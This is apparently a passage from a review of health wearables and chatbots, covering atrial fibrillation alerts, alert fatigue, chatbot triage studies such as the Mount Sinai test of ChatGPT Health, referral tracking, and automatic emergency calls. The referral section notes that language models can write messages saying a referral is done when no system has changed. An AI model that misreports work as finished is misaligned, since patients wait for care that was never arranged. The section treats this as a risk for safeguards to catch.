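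The Huawei Heart Study sent people notified of suspected atrial fibrillation to a telephone care centre and a network of hospitals, where staff examined them and recorded an ECG, for up to 24 hours if necessary (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Mobile photoplethysmographic technology to detect atrial fibrillation*). Guo, Zhang and Lip later extended the programme to 2.85 million users (2022, *Consumer-Led Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*).

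| Study | Participants | Received a notification | Followed up, with usable results | AF confirmed among those followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (Perez and colleagues) | 419,297 | 2,161 (0.52%) | 450 (21%) | 34% |
| Huawei, 2018–19 (Guo and colleagues) | 187,912 | 424 (0.23%) | 262 (62%) | 87% |
| Fitbit, 2020 (Lubitz and colleagues) | 455,699 | 4,728 (1.0%) | 1,057 (22%) | 32% |
| Huawei, 2018–21 (Guo and colleagues) | 2,852,217 | 12,244 (0.43%) | 5,227 (43%) | 94% |

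In both Apple's and Fitbit's studies, some participants received another notification while they were wearing the patch, so the researchers could compare the watch and the ECG at the same moment. The ECG showed AF for 84% of these notifications in Apple's study and 98.2% in Fitbit's. Far fewer of them were false than the two out of three that the studies' other results seem to suggest.

The two sets of figures measure different things. AF often comes and goes, and Apple's participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification, so a patch that detected no AF does not prove that the notification was wrong. The 34% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of first notifications that were correct. The 84% is probably too high because, as Lubitz and colleagues point out about all these studies, everyone in that comparison had already received one notification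 and so was more likely to have AF than the average wearer. For a first notification from Apple's 2019 algorithm, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 34% and 84%.

Huawei's higher confirmation rates may come from its stricter rule. After ten readings, the device sent a notification only if all ten looked like AF. With more readings, the share that looked like AF had to exceed a threshold, which the researchers set to keep the positive predictive value above 0.85. That target is an average over all notifications, so the least certain ones could fall well below it. The 424 people who received a notification had 265,139 suspected episodes, about 625 each, and doctors can easily confirm AF in someone who has it much of the time. The people who agreed to follow-up may also have been the ones with symptoms.

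Stanford Medicine (2019) presented Apple's 0.52% notification rate as easing concerns about too many notifications among healthy people. The rate shows that few participants were disturbed, but not what share of the notifications were correct. It also depends heavily on who was in the study and for how long. The average participant was 41, and the median monitoring time was 117 days. According to Muoio's *Apple Heart Study results*, 0.16% of participants under 40 received a notification, compared with about 3% of those aged 65 and over.

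Rates also rise with time. In the larger Huawei group, 0.10% of users had a suspected episode in the first 14 days, 0.97% in the second year and 3.86% after more than three years. The last figure is based on only 1,011 people, and those who monitored for that long may have had a reason to worry about their hearts. Still, a four-month study will understate how many people eventually get an alert.

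The low rates also meant some cases were missed. In *Monitoring Atrial Fibrillation Using Wearable Digital Technologies*, Stachteas, Bantidos and colleagues (2025) attribute Apple's low notification rate to a deliberate choice of high specificity to limit false alarms and alert fatigue. MedTech Dive reports that, of the 293,015 participants who had no notification and answered the final survey, 3,070 said they had since been diagnosed with AF. Some may have developed AF after the monitoring, so this is not a count of missed cases. Fitbit's patch data give a more direct measure, since its algorithm flagged 67.6% of the people whose patch showed AF that week.

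#### Newer accuracy figures

*Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies with about 17,000 patients and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. These figures are far higher than Fitbit's 67.6%, but they mostly measure performance on a different task. More than half of the studies tested an ECG that the wearer records on purpose, often in cardiology patients whom doctors were already examining. A background pulse check has to detect an episode that may come at any hour, while the wearer is moving about.

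The patients were also unusually likely to have AF. Their median age was 66.5, and about 11% had the condition. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97% give a positive predictive value of 80%. If only 1% of the people tested had AF, the predictive value would be 24%, with roughly three false positives for every true positive.

The pooled figures may be too favourable. Barrera and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the results varied widely between studies. In the one study that tested a Fitbit, sensitivity was 66% and specificity 79%. Barrera and colleagues also included the Apple Heart Study, which its investigators said they had not designed to measure sensitivity or specificity.

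### The burden on clinics

Someone has to check whether each notification is correct. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, estimated how much ECG recording this would produce if every notified wearer had the week of monitoring that the Apple and Fitbit studies offered. They applied the two studies' average notification rate, 0.8%, to 560 million smartwatch users, which gives about 4.5 million notified people and 31 million days of recordings.

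According to the perspective, this monitoring would confirm 3.5 million cases of AF. But the patches found AF in only about a third of the people who wore them, and at that rate the number would be about 1.5 million. The 31 million days are also an upper estimate for one round of notifications, because only about a fifth of the notified participants in the two studies returned a usable patch. At that rate, the total would be nearer 7 million days. However, both studies lasted about four months, and more people would receive notifications over time.

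Johnson and colleagues doubt that this is a good use of a limited supply of monitors and trained staff. A week's monitoring finds AF in about a third of notified wearers, compared with 9–10% of unselected patients and 15–24% of people who have had a stroke, so their objection cannot be that it finds too few cases. Their stronger argument is that many wearers with newly found AF have little to gain. The average age of those with AF was 59 in Apple's study and 56 in Huawei's, and many people of that age have too low a risk of stroke to benefit from blood thinners, so a correct notification may be of no use to them. No prospective study had yet shown that treating AF found by a wearable improves health.

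Stroke patients stand to gain more from the same monitor than notified wearers do, but they often get less than the recommended 72 hours of monitoring because of cost and limited access. It is unknown whether notified wearers reduce these patients' access to monitoring, and Johnson and colleagues call for studies to find out.

Software could reduce the work by reading the recordings and passing only important findings to a person. In an earlier study that Johnson also led, an AI system called DeepRhythmAI was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss an arrhythmia, but it produced 12 false positives per 1,000 days of recording, compared with the technicians' 5. Over a week of monitoring, about 8% of people would get a false positive from the AI and 3% from technicians. If all 4.5 million notified wearers had a patch for a week, the AI would wrongly report an arrhythmia in about 360,000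 of them, and technicians in about 130,000. Doctors would have to catch those errors before anyone started treatment, which would offset some of the work saved.

Many watches can already record an ECG, which could serve as a simpler filter. The watch could prompt the wearer to record one as soon as it detects an irregular pulse, and forward only the recordings in which software finds an arrhythmia. This would also avoid the 13-day wait for a patch. However, it would miss people whose episode ends before they see the prompt and those who cannot get a readable recording.

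### Fatigue in hospitals and at home

The term "alert fatigue" comes from hospitals and clinics, where staff get frequent alarms from bedside monitors and frequent drug-interaction warnings from prescribing software. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed nurses and timed their responses to alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more of these nonactionable alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

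*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is a study of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition reduce acceptance more than gradual desensitization does, in which case removing repeats should help more than a break from alerts.

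These findings apply only partly to consumers. A nurse may hear scores of alarms in a shift, whereas 99% of Fitbit's participants received no AF notification in four months. Overload cannot explain why someone ignores their first heart alert. Overload could matter for glucose alarms, which may sound several times in a night, and for a watch that mixes rare medical warnings with daily prompts to stand up or breathe. Zhu and colleagues' prototype, with roughly one false alert per five hours of monitoring, would also come much closer to hospital conditions.

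A nurse who is tired of alarms responds slowly but is still on the ward, with colleagues who can hear the same alarm. A consumer wearing a device can switch off a notification once and never receive it again. Alert fatigue in consumers may therefore lead to a sudden end to all alerts, which nobody else notices, rather than to slower responses.

Direct evidence of alert fatigue among consumers is scarce. The nearest is that Huawei watch users with hypertension took fewer blood pressure readings after the seventh alert. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could users having seen a doctor by then, started treatment and felt less need to measure.

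Drop-out from the rhythm studies is poor evidence of alert fatigue. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that only 945 of Apple's 2,161 notified participants attended the first video visit. But they were responding to their first notification, and 57% of the 1,376 who answered a survey 90 days later had contacted a health care provider outside the study. In Fitbit's survey, the most common reason for skipping the study's visit was that the participant had talked to their own doctor instead.

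The 57% also shows how much ordinary care a notification can generate, even when a study offers a free alternative. The figure may be too high for notified people as a whole, since those who took the notification seriously were probably more likely to return the survey. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* reports a wider concern that repeatedly screening people at minimal risk leads to extra visits, then to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

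Evidence on anxiety is also older than the current products. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* covers 86 people who contacted a research team in 2019 about an irregular heart rate notification. Only five of them turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 whom staff assessed with a modified anxiety questionnaire, 34.2% reported mild anxiety about the notifications and 7.9% reported moderate anxiety, although the average score was in the range for no anxiety disorder.

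Those results are weak evidence about watches, because at least 71 of the 86 had received the notification from a home blood pressure monitor alone. People who call a research team may also be more worried than those who don't. In Fitbit's study, only 0.25% of participants reported stress or anxiety from taking part, but that percentage includes the 99% who never received a notification. The published figure doesn't show how many of the 1,124 participants who reported stress or anxiety were among the 4,728 who received one. If most were, the rate in that group would be substantial.

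Manufacturers could clarify much about alert fatigue by publishing how many users turn off each type of alert and how many alerts those users received before doing so. Surveys are a poor substitute because people who have stopped reading alerts are unlikely to answer questions about them.

### Ways to reduce false alarms, and their costs

Apple's study shows that rhythm algorithms are more often right about AF when they wait for several irregular readings. A simultaneous ECG showed AF in 71% of cases when the watch found a single irregular tachogram, and in 84% when it had found enough of them to send a notification. Fitbit's rule was stricter, requiring 11 irregular readings in a row over at least 30 minutes.

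The gain is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. If each reading had an independent 3% chance of a false result, at least five out of six would be wrong only about once in seven million sets of six. But errors repeat in the same people, as with the hypertension feature. Someone with frequent extra heartbeats, for example, has an irregular pulse in both the morning and the afternoon.

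Waiting for confirmation also delays alerts and reduces sensitivity. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the 2019 Apple rule needs at least an hour and a quarter if the wearer is in AF throughout, so it can miss shorter episodes. Fitbit's algorithm requires the wearer to keep still and gathered most of its data during sleep. Among participants whose patch showed AF, 22% had it only while awake. An hour's delay is acceptable for AF but would defeat the purpose of a cardiac arrest alarm.

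Graded urgency means sending a quiet message when the evidence is weak or the danger is distant, and keeping the loud alarm for emergencies. The threshold rule supports this, because a suggestion to take a home reading disturbs the user less than an alarm in the night and so is worth sending at a lower probability. However, the software has to judge how serious a problem is as well as whether there is one, and sending only a quiet message about a serious event is close to missing it. Users may also learn to ignore the quiet messages, so a manufacturer would need to check that people still open them after a year.

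Rate limits stop a tool from repeating alerts, and Ancker and colleagues' findings suggest this is worth doing. But an open alert can then block new ones, even if the user has dismissed it, as in Zhu and colleagues' prototype. A safer limit would block repeat alerts about the same finding but let through alerts about anything worse, such as a longer episode or a much faster pulse. The tool could also ask users whether they have acted on the first alert and keep reminding those who have not.

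A personal baseline compares users with their own past rather than with a fixed limit. A resting pulse that climbs from 55 to 80 is a large change for that person, but it would never trigger an alarm set at 100. Someone whose pulse is normally 102 would stop getting a useless alarm every day. But the software needs some weeks of data first, and it will treat whatever it records in those weeks as normal. A person who is already in AF when they first put on the watch would have an irregular baseline. A slow decline can also shift the baseline, so that no single day looks unusual. Keeping a fixed outer limit alongside the personal one guards against both problems, but brings back some of the false alarms that the baseline had removed.

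## Automated referral: telling a user where to seek care

Chatbots now advise many people on where to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a US health policy organisation. In it, 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Referral can mean advising the user, as in the examples so far, or sending the case to a service, such as a clinic or nurse line, which then has to accept it. Both depend on triage, the sorting of cases by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

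### Sending a case and closing it

Suppose an app finds signs of a heart problem, sends a request to a cardiology clinic and tells the user "We have referred you". If the request goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the user waits for a call from a clinic that doesn't know about them. This could be worse than no referral, because a user who knew that nothing had been arranged might have phoned the clinic.

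According to *ClinGuard*, staff in ordinary health care often place referrals without confirming receipt, and patients get lost between primary care and the specialist's scheduling desk. Language models add another risk because they can write a message that reads like a finished step when nothing has changed in any system. The framework therefore treats text as an explanation, never as proof that the work is done. It requires software to transmit the referral, obtain an acknowledgement, track the case until it closes, and escalate any delay. Its developers have tried it on past hospital records but not in live care.

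Someone has to check that the patient was seen, because a clinic that acknowledges a referral may still decline it or offer an appointment that the patient misses. If a step isn't completed by its deadline, the software should tell the user that the referral has failed and where to go instead. The deadline might be minutes for chest pain and a week for a changing mole. Until the clinic accepts the referral, the software should tell the user only that it has sent a request.

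A similar gap exists when a tool only gives advice and no clinic is involved. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, but a tool that never follows up can't distinguish those patients from people who stayed at home and got worse.

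### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The company says the service isn't for diagnosis or treatment, but also says it helps recommend how urgently to follow up with a clinician. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested that function two days after the launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

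Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios across 21 specialties, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied whether the patient was white or Black, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as limited insurance.

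Three physicians independently set the correct level for each case, using published guidelines and their own judgement. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the cases they chose a single level, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results cover only the cases with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
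|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

Over-triage of a non-urgent case here means any advice more urgent than monitoring at home. ChatGPT Health mostly erred by one level, telling people to see a doctor in the next few weeks, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. The 64.8% is therefore no measure of needless emergency visits. It also depended heavily on what the chatbot knew, falling from 95.3% with symptoms alone to 34.4% with test results. (The paper's abstract gives 35% and 48% in a sentence about failures at the two extremes, but these are the shares of correct answers.)

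The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 64 responses to only four cases, two versions each of a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it made no such error in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither figure is the rate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

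The misleading remarks had a smaller effect than the headline odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In cases with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a misleading remark and 3.3% of those without. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their data are compatible with an under-triage rate from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients.

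### An asthma attack rated too low

One of the asthma cases is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has had only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. Blood oxygen is 93–94%, and peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can blow out air, is 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. According to the study's supplement, these findings together indicate impending respiratory failure.

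In its explanations, ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but it also wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In 13 of 16 responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The chatbot detected the danger but recommended the wrong action. It based its advice on whether the patient was in respiratory failure at that moment, when it should have considered whether someone whose inhaler was barely helping could reach that point during a two-day wait to see a doctor.

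A developer could add a check that raises the urgency whenever an explanation mentions a listed danger sign. This would have caught the error. The check would also need to recognise when an explanation mentions a sign only to rule it out, or it would send many people to hospital for symptoms they don't have.

The ketoacidosis errors followed the same pattern. In five of the 16 responses to the version with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two, and several of its explanations cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. Without those results, it sent the patient to the emergency department every time. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information that real users provide. Their emergency cases give that argument little support, because under-triage was 56% with test results and 47% without, a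 difference that could be due to chance.

### Crisis messages

When a user describes suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios, each in two versions, and ran each version under 16 conditions. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases, and in 41 of the 224 responses.

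The clearest inconsistency involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the supplement are better evidence of inconsistency than of inversion. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who had identified a method, 23 of 96 (24%) to those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and two of 32 (6%) to the patient with passive thoughts. All 23 banners for active thoughts without a method came from one scenario. Even so, five of the six cases with an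 identified method never produced the banner, which is a serious fault regardless of how the lower-risk cases did.

The chatbot can still give advice when the banner is missing. In the overdose scenario, every reply recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, one of the two urgency levels that the physicians accepted. But a person in crisis at night needs someone they can call immediately.

Other chatbots also give incomplete crisis responses. *Large language models for late-life depression* evaluated the whole reply instead of a banner. Out of 30 answers from each chatbot, it rated the crisis response complete in 12 from ChatGPT, 8 from Gemini and 4 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

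### Objections and later tests

OpenAI disputes the design of the Mount Sinai test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that it built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) also reports OpenAI's point that access was still limited, with a waiting list. Limited access reduces the number of people at risk but does not make the service more accurate.

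The objection about conversation is fair, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. The 52% is therefore based on forced first answers. The objection is weaker for the asthma case with test results, because the chatbot already had enough information to recognise the danger. A real user might also stop reading after the first reply.

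Reviewers raised similar concerns before publication. In the peer review file, one doubted that the written cases resembled real messages and thought that people in an emergency would be more likely to call 911. Another pointed out that the chatbot had not truly faced 960 tests, since varying race, sex and circumstances hardly changed its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each variation. This justifies the design for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often real users get bad advice.

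In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format matters. They gave the plain version of each of the 60 cases to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some runs they rewrote the case as a patient might put it, and in some they let the model answer freely instead of choosing a letter.

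| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores differ little, but under-triage of the emergencies ranges from 17% to 50%. Much of that range comes from how the answers were scored. Two language models sorted the free answers into the original four levels, which include "within 24–48 hours" and "now" but no level for "today". With patient-style messages, free answers to the symptoms-only emergencies typically told the patient to be seen that day, and the ketoacidosis answers added to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The scoring models classified this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across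 all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation improves the models' triage. They now withdraw that as a general claim, because free-text answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse than the original prompt. The new results are also limited, because only one physician checked the rewritten cases and a small sample of the answers, and the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

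That physician also disagreed that the asthma cases needed an emergency department. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors behind the 52%, so most of that figure rests on a disputed standard. But all six later models sent the asthma patient whose case included test results to the emergency department every time they answered the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. Neither the prompt nor the forced letter can fully explain that difference. The 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the failure on this case looks like a weakness of the product as it was in January 2026.

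Newer models still make this error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 responses to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so these rates do not measure how much ChatGPT has improved since January.

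### What is lost between the chatbot and the user

Researchers were auditing symptom checkers, apps that ask users a series of questions, well before people took their symptoms to chatbots. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews this work, including audits from the early 2020s. Average accuracy in choosing the right level of care ranged from 26% to 88% for the apps, 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople. The apps' accuracy varied so much that a user could learn almost nothing about any one of them from an average for the whole category.

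An audit in which researchers type in a complete case cannot show what happens when patients describe their own symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to list likely conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

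When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people described the scenario to them, a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of people included one in their final answer. The first drop occurred when users described the scenario, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information. The second occurred when users had to choose from a list of suggestions, only about a third of which were right.

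The results were different for level of care, which is what referral depends on. Given complete information, the models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, a drop of at least 12 percentage points. The models' own errors, at 44% of cases, were therefore the larger problem for referral. People who used a chatbot did no better at choosing the level of care than those who used their usual methods, and did worse at naming conditions.

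In one case, two users sent the chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI said that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may well make fewer errors themselves, but finding out whether users now tell them more, or follow their advice more reliably, would take another experiment with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results only weakly matched those from real users.

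A tool that asks structured questions may help users more than a general chatbot does. In a randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people's accuracy in choosing where to seek care rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after they used the symptom checker Ada, but did not change after they used ChatGPT. Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that needed only self-care. The share of these that people recognised rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after they used Ada, but fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after they used ChatGPT. Still, of the people who were wrong at first and got correct advice from Ada, only 37% changed to the right answer.

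### Testing the rule "when unsure, send to emergency care"

Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer of the care management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that chatbots "need to err on the side of caution". The simplest way to do so is to send users to emergency care in every uncertain case. The threshold rule for alarms supports this up to a point, because a missed emergency is usually far worse than an unnecessary trip.

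Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency. The chatbot correctly sends 16 of the 20 to the emergency department, is unsure about three and is confidently wrong about one. It is also unsure about 100 of the 980 people without an emergency. A rule that sends everyone it is unsure about to hospital would send another 103 people, three of whom need to be there. That is about 33 needless trips for each extra emergency caught, which could be acceptable if it avoids a death. If the chatbot were unsure about half of the people without an emergency, there would be about 163 needless trips for each extra emergency caught.

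Test scores can hide this problem. Half of the 50 cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would catch every emergency and score 50%. In the example above, the same program would be right for only 2% of users.

Users who make an unnecessary trip may face a bill and hours of waiting, and a few wasted visits could cause something like alert fatigue. In one study in the systematic review of AI triage tools, 60% of people who got over-cautious advice intended to follow it. A doctor told Fox News that over-triage can overwhelm emergency departments and delay care for people who need it. This is a prediction, but the number of users makes it plausible. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice. If one in 100 of them asked about new symptoms, and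 the first set of assumptions held, the rule would produce about 40,000 needless emergency recommendations a day worldwide.

The rule also depends on the chatbot detecting its own uncertainty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each triage decision. 95.6% of the ratings were high confidence, including all 23 for under-triaged emergencies. A rule that relied on those ratings would have corrected none of these errors.

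It is often better for a chatbot to ask a question before telling a user where to seek care. *CARE-Bench* treats a request for missing information, with brief safety precautions, as the correct response when a chatbot can't yet choose a level of care. Doctors also depend on asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, argues that chatbots must get better at drawing out details that patients don't realise are relevant.

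But questions take time, and a user may close the app before answering. A safer rule would send anyone with a clear danger sign to emergency care without further questions. For everyone else, the chatbot could begin with a short instruction that is enough on its own if the user doesn't reply, such as "Get seen today, and call an ambulance if you can't finish a sentence", and then ask the one or two questions most likely to change the advice. The instruction needs to come first and stand out. *CARE-Bench* criticises a reply that put its key request at the end, where a dizzy user could easily miss it.

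## Alerts sent to family, contacts and emergency services

A user can ignore advice to go to hospital. But once a watch has phoned for an ambulance or a chatbot has messaged a friend, someone else knows something private, such as where the user is or that they have talked about suicide, and the user can't take that back if the software was wrong.

False alarms also burden people who neither bought the device nor chose its alert threshold. A false emergency call takes up a dispatcher's time and perhaps an ambulance crew's, and another caller may wait longer. The buyer wants a device that misses nothing and the manufacturer wants to satisfy the buyer, so both have reason to accept more false calls than the emergency centre would.

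### The argument for acting without asking

The argument for sending such an alert without asking the user at that moment has four premises:

1. Serious harm is imminent, so waiting for permission could cost a life.
2. The software detects the danger accurately enough.
3. The recipient can help.
4. The user agreed beforehand, or cannot be asked.

This argument applies well to someone whose heart stops while they are alone at home. They lose consciousness within seconds and will almost certainly die without help, and an ambulance crew might save them. The only serious doubt is whether the alert is accurate. The argument applies much less well to someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

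The claim that the danger is imminent is the hardest part of that case to defend. An alert that first needs a human reviewer may come too late for someone minutes from death, and if the danger is days away, there is time to ask the person first. Defenders can reply that people in despair sometimes refuse help they would have wanted a month earlier. That is a good reason to send an alert, but it depends on what the user agreed to when well, so the justification becomes consent rather than urgency.

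When the emergency being detected is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Alerts also have to be accurate enough for the people who respond to them, and usually nobody asks those people. Even a correct alert may not bring help, because the friend who receives it may be asleep, may panic or may be the cause of the distress.

Prior consent is a weaker justification for sending an alert than it seems, because a person setting up a new phone is unlikely to be thinking about the emergency in which the setting will matter. If the feature is on by default, the person may never have made a decision about it. The other justification, that the user "cannot be asked", is easy to misjudge. Software can detect only that nobody responded, which is as true of a skier who misses the prompt because the phone is deep in a jacket pocket as it is of an unconscious driver.

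### From detection to the emergency call

Fall, crash and loss-of-pulse detection all check whether the user responds before calling for help. This check removes false alarms and is the closest these features come to asking permission. Onmanorama's *How a gifted watch saved man's life after sudden collapse* (2026) describes the steps for falls, Apple describes them for car crashes, and Google describes them for loss of pulse on its Pixel Watch.

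| | Apple fall detection | Apple Crash Detection | Google loss-of-pulse detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hard fall | Severe car crash | No pulse, no movement |
| Check for response | Alarm and vibration, then about a minute without movement | Alarm and on-screen alert for 10 seconds | Vibration and on-screen question for about 15 seconds |
| Countdown | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 20 seconds |
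| Call | Recorded message with location | Recorded message with location | Recorded message with location |
| Initial setting | On from age 55 | On | Off until the user sets it up |

Apple's two features also send the user's location to their emergency contacts. A crash call gives the emergency services the user's location even if the user has turned Location Services off. Most people who turn that setting off would probably still want an ambulance to find them, but the override goes against a choice they made.

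Onmanorama describes the case of Muhammad Islam, who was at home with shortness of breath and collapsed when he went to take out the rubbish. He woke on the ground, pulled himself onto a chair and then heard sirens. His watch had called for help. Doctors found a blood clot in his lungs. Three of the premises clearly held, since he was in danger, unconscious and within reach of an ambulance. His case can't show how often the watch misses a fall or calls when nobody needs help.

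Loss-of-pulse detection needs more steps before the check, because a loose strap can produce a signal that looks like a stopped heart. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three tests that the signal has to pass in turn. First, the pulsing part of the watch's optical signal must drop suddenly while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has just stopped. Finally, the watch switches on extra lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse that the first reading missed. Google designed the sequence to take less than a minute.

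If all three tests indicate a lost pulse, the watch prompts the wearer to confirm that they are all right. The wearer can cancel the process at this stage by tapping or moving their arm, but once the countdown starts, they can cancel only by tapping. The call can still fail, for example if the phone has a weak signal.

Apple's recorded crash message plays aloud as well as to the emergency operator, so people nearby can hear what has happened. People near a Pixel Watch hear the countdown but not the message to the operator, although they can tap the screen to join the call. Keeping the message from them seems a mistake in a cardiac arrest, because a bystander who understood the problem could start resuscitation before the ambulance came.

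### Google's loss-of-pulse evaluation

Because researchers can't recruit people and wait for their hearts to stop, Google's team recorded signals from patients while doctors briefly stopped their hearts to test an implanted defibrillator. The signal at the wrist looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to a healthy volunteer's arm, so the team could develop and test the algorithm mostly with tourniquets.

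*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the watch detected loss of pulse with a sensitivity of 67.23% in the tourniquet test (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%). In two further studies of everyday wear, the watch made one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years.

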